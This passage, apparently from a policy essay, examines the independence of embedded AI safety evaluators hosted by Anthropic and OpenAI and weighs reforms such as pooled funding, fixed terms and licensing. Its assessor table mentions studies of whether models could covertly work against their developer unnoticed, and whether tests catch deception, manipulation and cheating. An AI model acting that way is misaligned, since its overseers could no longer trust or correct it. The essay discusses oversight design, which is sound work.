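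Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A damaging report from Faculty could therefore hurt a business that its parent company has invested in. This relationship seems to break the Forum's condition on other commercial business, which the evaluators published days after Anthropic's announcement.

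Neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release about the evaluation, according to NPR. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR back to the press releases. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". That is true, and it's a reason to explain how Faculty will handle the conflict.

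Accenture's problem is the fee and the other business, but it depends less than METR on future access. It has thousands of other clients and would survive if Anthropic never gave it access again. METR would lose much of what makes its work valuable if the leading developers shut it out.

Anthropic has since given METR staff access close to that of its own employees, so it now hosts two reviewers with different weaknesses. If Faculty and METR studied the same question separately and could publish their disagreements, a reader could learn more from their agreement than from agreement between two reviewers with the same conflict of interest. But Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators, so it might be able to stop Faculty from publishing a disagreement.

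### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects which staff it can speak to |
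| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
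| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff start in early December and stay for six weeks. They take no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

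Two terms help Transluce resist pressure. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute past its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. OpenAI's staff use these models before anyone outside knows much about them, and Transluce will have access to at least one. The committee will learn what Transluce found, but the public will get only the results for models already on sale.

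The timing also makes Transluce somewhat dependent on OpenAI. The two intend to do a deeper assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating with OpenAI for better access while it writes its report on the company. Transluce discloses that the follow-up isn't final, which at least lets readers take this into account.

METR has more freedom over its method. OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, let METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed training run and access. But OpenAI chose its largest run as the subject, and METR can't examine a smaller one unless OpenAI agrees.

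Goodfire is the least like an outside reviewer. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for Goodfire's findings and to use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might get another offer from OpenAI has more to lose than an ordinary contractor.

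### Do the agreements meet Altman's pledge?

On the evidence so far, outside reviewers do not get the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its arrangement a pilot in the title of its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly how its working conditions limit its work, and it regards that right as essential.

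Reviewers' access differs most clearly from an employee's in the restrictions on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She pointed out that staff help reviewers find their blind spots.

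An approved list also lets the developer choose who gives evidence. OpenAI may leave people off only because they are busy or know nothing relevant, but an employee with a complaint probably won't get onto the list, because the approval process tells the company who wants to complain.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides could be right, since access can be deep in a few places and still fall well short of an employee's.

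Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Different terms seem reasonable when the assessors are studying different things, but the objection about the final say is a good one. (Mother Jones discloses a conflict too, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

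OpenAI now justifies the agreements by a different commitment, writing that they support its promises under the White House accord, as ITPro reported. The accord didn't specify how independent reviews should work, so almost any serious arrangement would satisfy it. thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but suspects the company is retreating from what Altman promised.

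### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise to host embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

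OpenAI's explanation appears to be the one that SecurityWeek quoted, that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

These accounts don't contradict each other, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company is retreating from a promise. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them. Korbak's criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on why they were fired, because anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge.

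The dismissals may make reviewers' work harder. A reviewer depends on insiders to explain where the records are and which questions to ask. If employees see a company dismiss the person who helped the last investigators, they may be more guarded with the next team, even if he was dismissed for breaking an unrelated rule. The protection from retaliation that the Forum's letter calls for won't be much use unless it covers the employees who help reviewers as well as the reviewers.

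### Paying reviewers from a common fund

Developers could pay into a fund that hires reviewers for all of them, as the central fund in Gujarat did, so no single developer could reward a reviewer with a fee. At $1 million or more each, two AAL-2 audits a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost at least $12 million a year, which the companies could easily afford.

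A fund needs somebody to run it, and developers would want seats on the board. If developers could also stop contributing whenever they liked, a reviewer who upset two large contributors might still lose funding. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it needs a law, and whoever controlled the levy would gain influence over the reviews. A fund also wouldn't help METR, which doesn't take fees.

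### Letting someone else assign the reviewer

A third party, such as a government institute or the fund's managers, could assign a review team to each developer. In the example of three honest teams, the developer could then no longer hire the one that says 1%. Developers would have less reason to fear for their secrets if they could vet every qualified team before anyone knew which team would review which company.

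Assigning reviewers at random works only if there are several teams to choose from. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but SecureBio's biologists couldn't take over METR's work on monitoring systems. If a field has only two qualified teams, a random draw adds little randomness. Anthropic has six METR staff in its offices, and OpenAI will have six from Apollo. Two teams of that size at each of the six companies would take 72 people, who would need to be among the most sought-after specialists in the industry.

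Assignment could also cost reviewers some cooperation, since a company might tell a stranger less, at least at first.

### Fixed terms and rotation

A fixed term can protect a reviewer from being removed for its findings. The developer might agree to host a reviewer for two years and to end the arrangement early only for a stated cause, such as a leak. The reviewer could then publish a harsh report in the third month and still have access in the fourth. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would give a reviewer many occasions to displease the developer. The drawback is that a developer might have to keep an incompetent reviewer who hadn't broken any rule.

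A reviewer who hopes for a second term also has a reason to go easy on the developer near the end of the first. Rotation removes that reason by making every reviewer leave when the term ends, and a new team may notice things the old one had got used to. But each new team has to spend scarce time learning how the developer's systems work. If that takes two months, a team that rotates every year spends about 17% of its time learning, compared with about 6% for one that rotates every three years. With so few teams, the developer would also soon see the same people again.

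Cooling-off periods temporarily stop someone who has worked inside one developer from joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI's protocols include them along with conflict disclosures. A similar ban on joining the developer under review would help neutrality, because a reviewer who hopes for a job there may not want to embarrass a future employer. Either rule makes reviewing a less attractive career, since developers are the obvious employers for people with these skills. Paying people during the cooling-off period would help, but a nonprofit may not be able to afford it.

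### Licensing

A public body could license reviewers and withdraw the licence from any who hid a conflict of interest or reviewed a client too leniently. The risk of losing a licence would give reviewers a reason to resist pressure from developers, and they could cite the licensing rules when refusing a bad contract term. California's proposed registry of AI auditors would be a modest step toward such licensing.

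Licensing suits fields where people know what good work looks like, and in AI review they don't yet. A regulator that wrote detailed requirements in 2026 might exclude a small team with a better method, or demand paperwork that only a firm like Accenture could manage. Either would worsen the shortage. A licence based mainly on disclosure and conflicts of interest would be safer for now, because regulators can write those rules without knowing which tests work.

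Fixed terms and a common fund don't need many more reviewers, so the shortage of reviewers makes them more practical in the next year or two than random assignment or frequent rotation. Developers could start with fixed terms, which would require them to give up little except the power to remove a reviewer they dislike.
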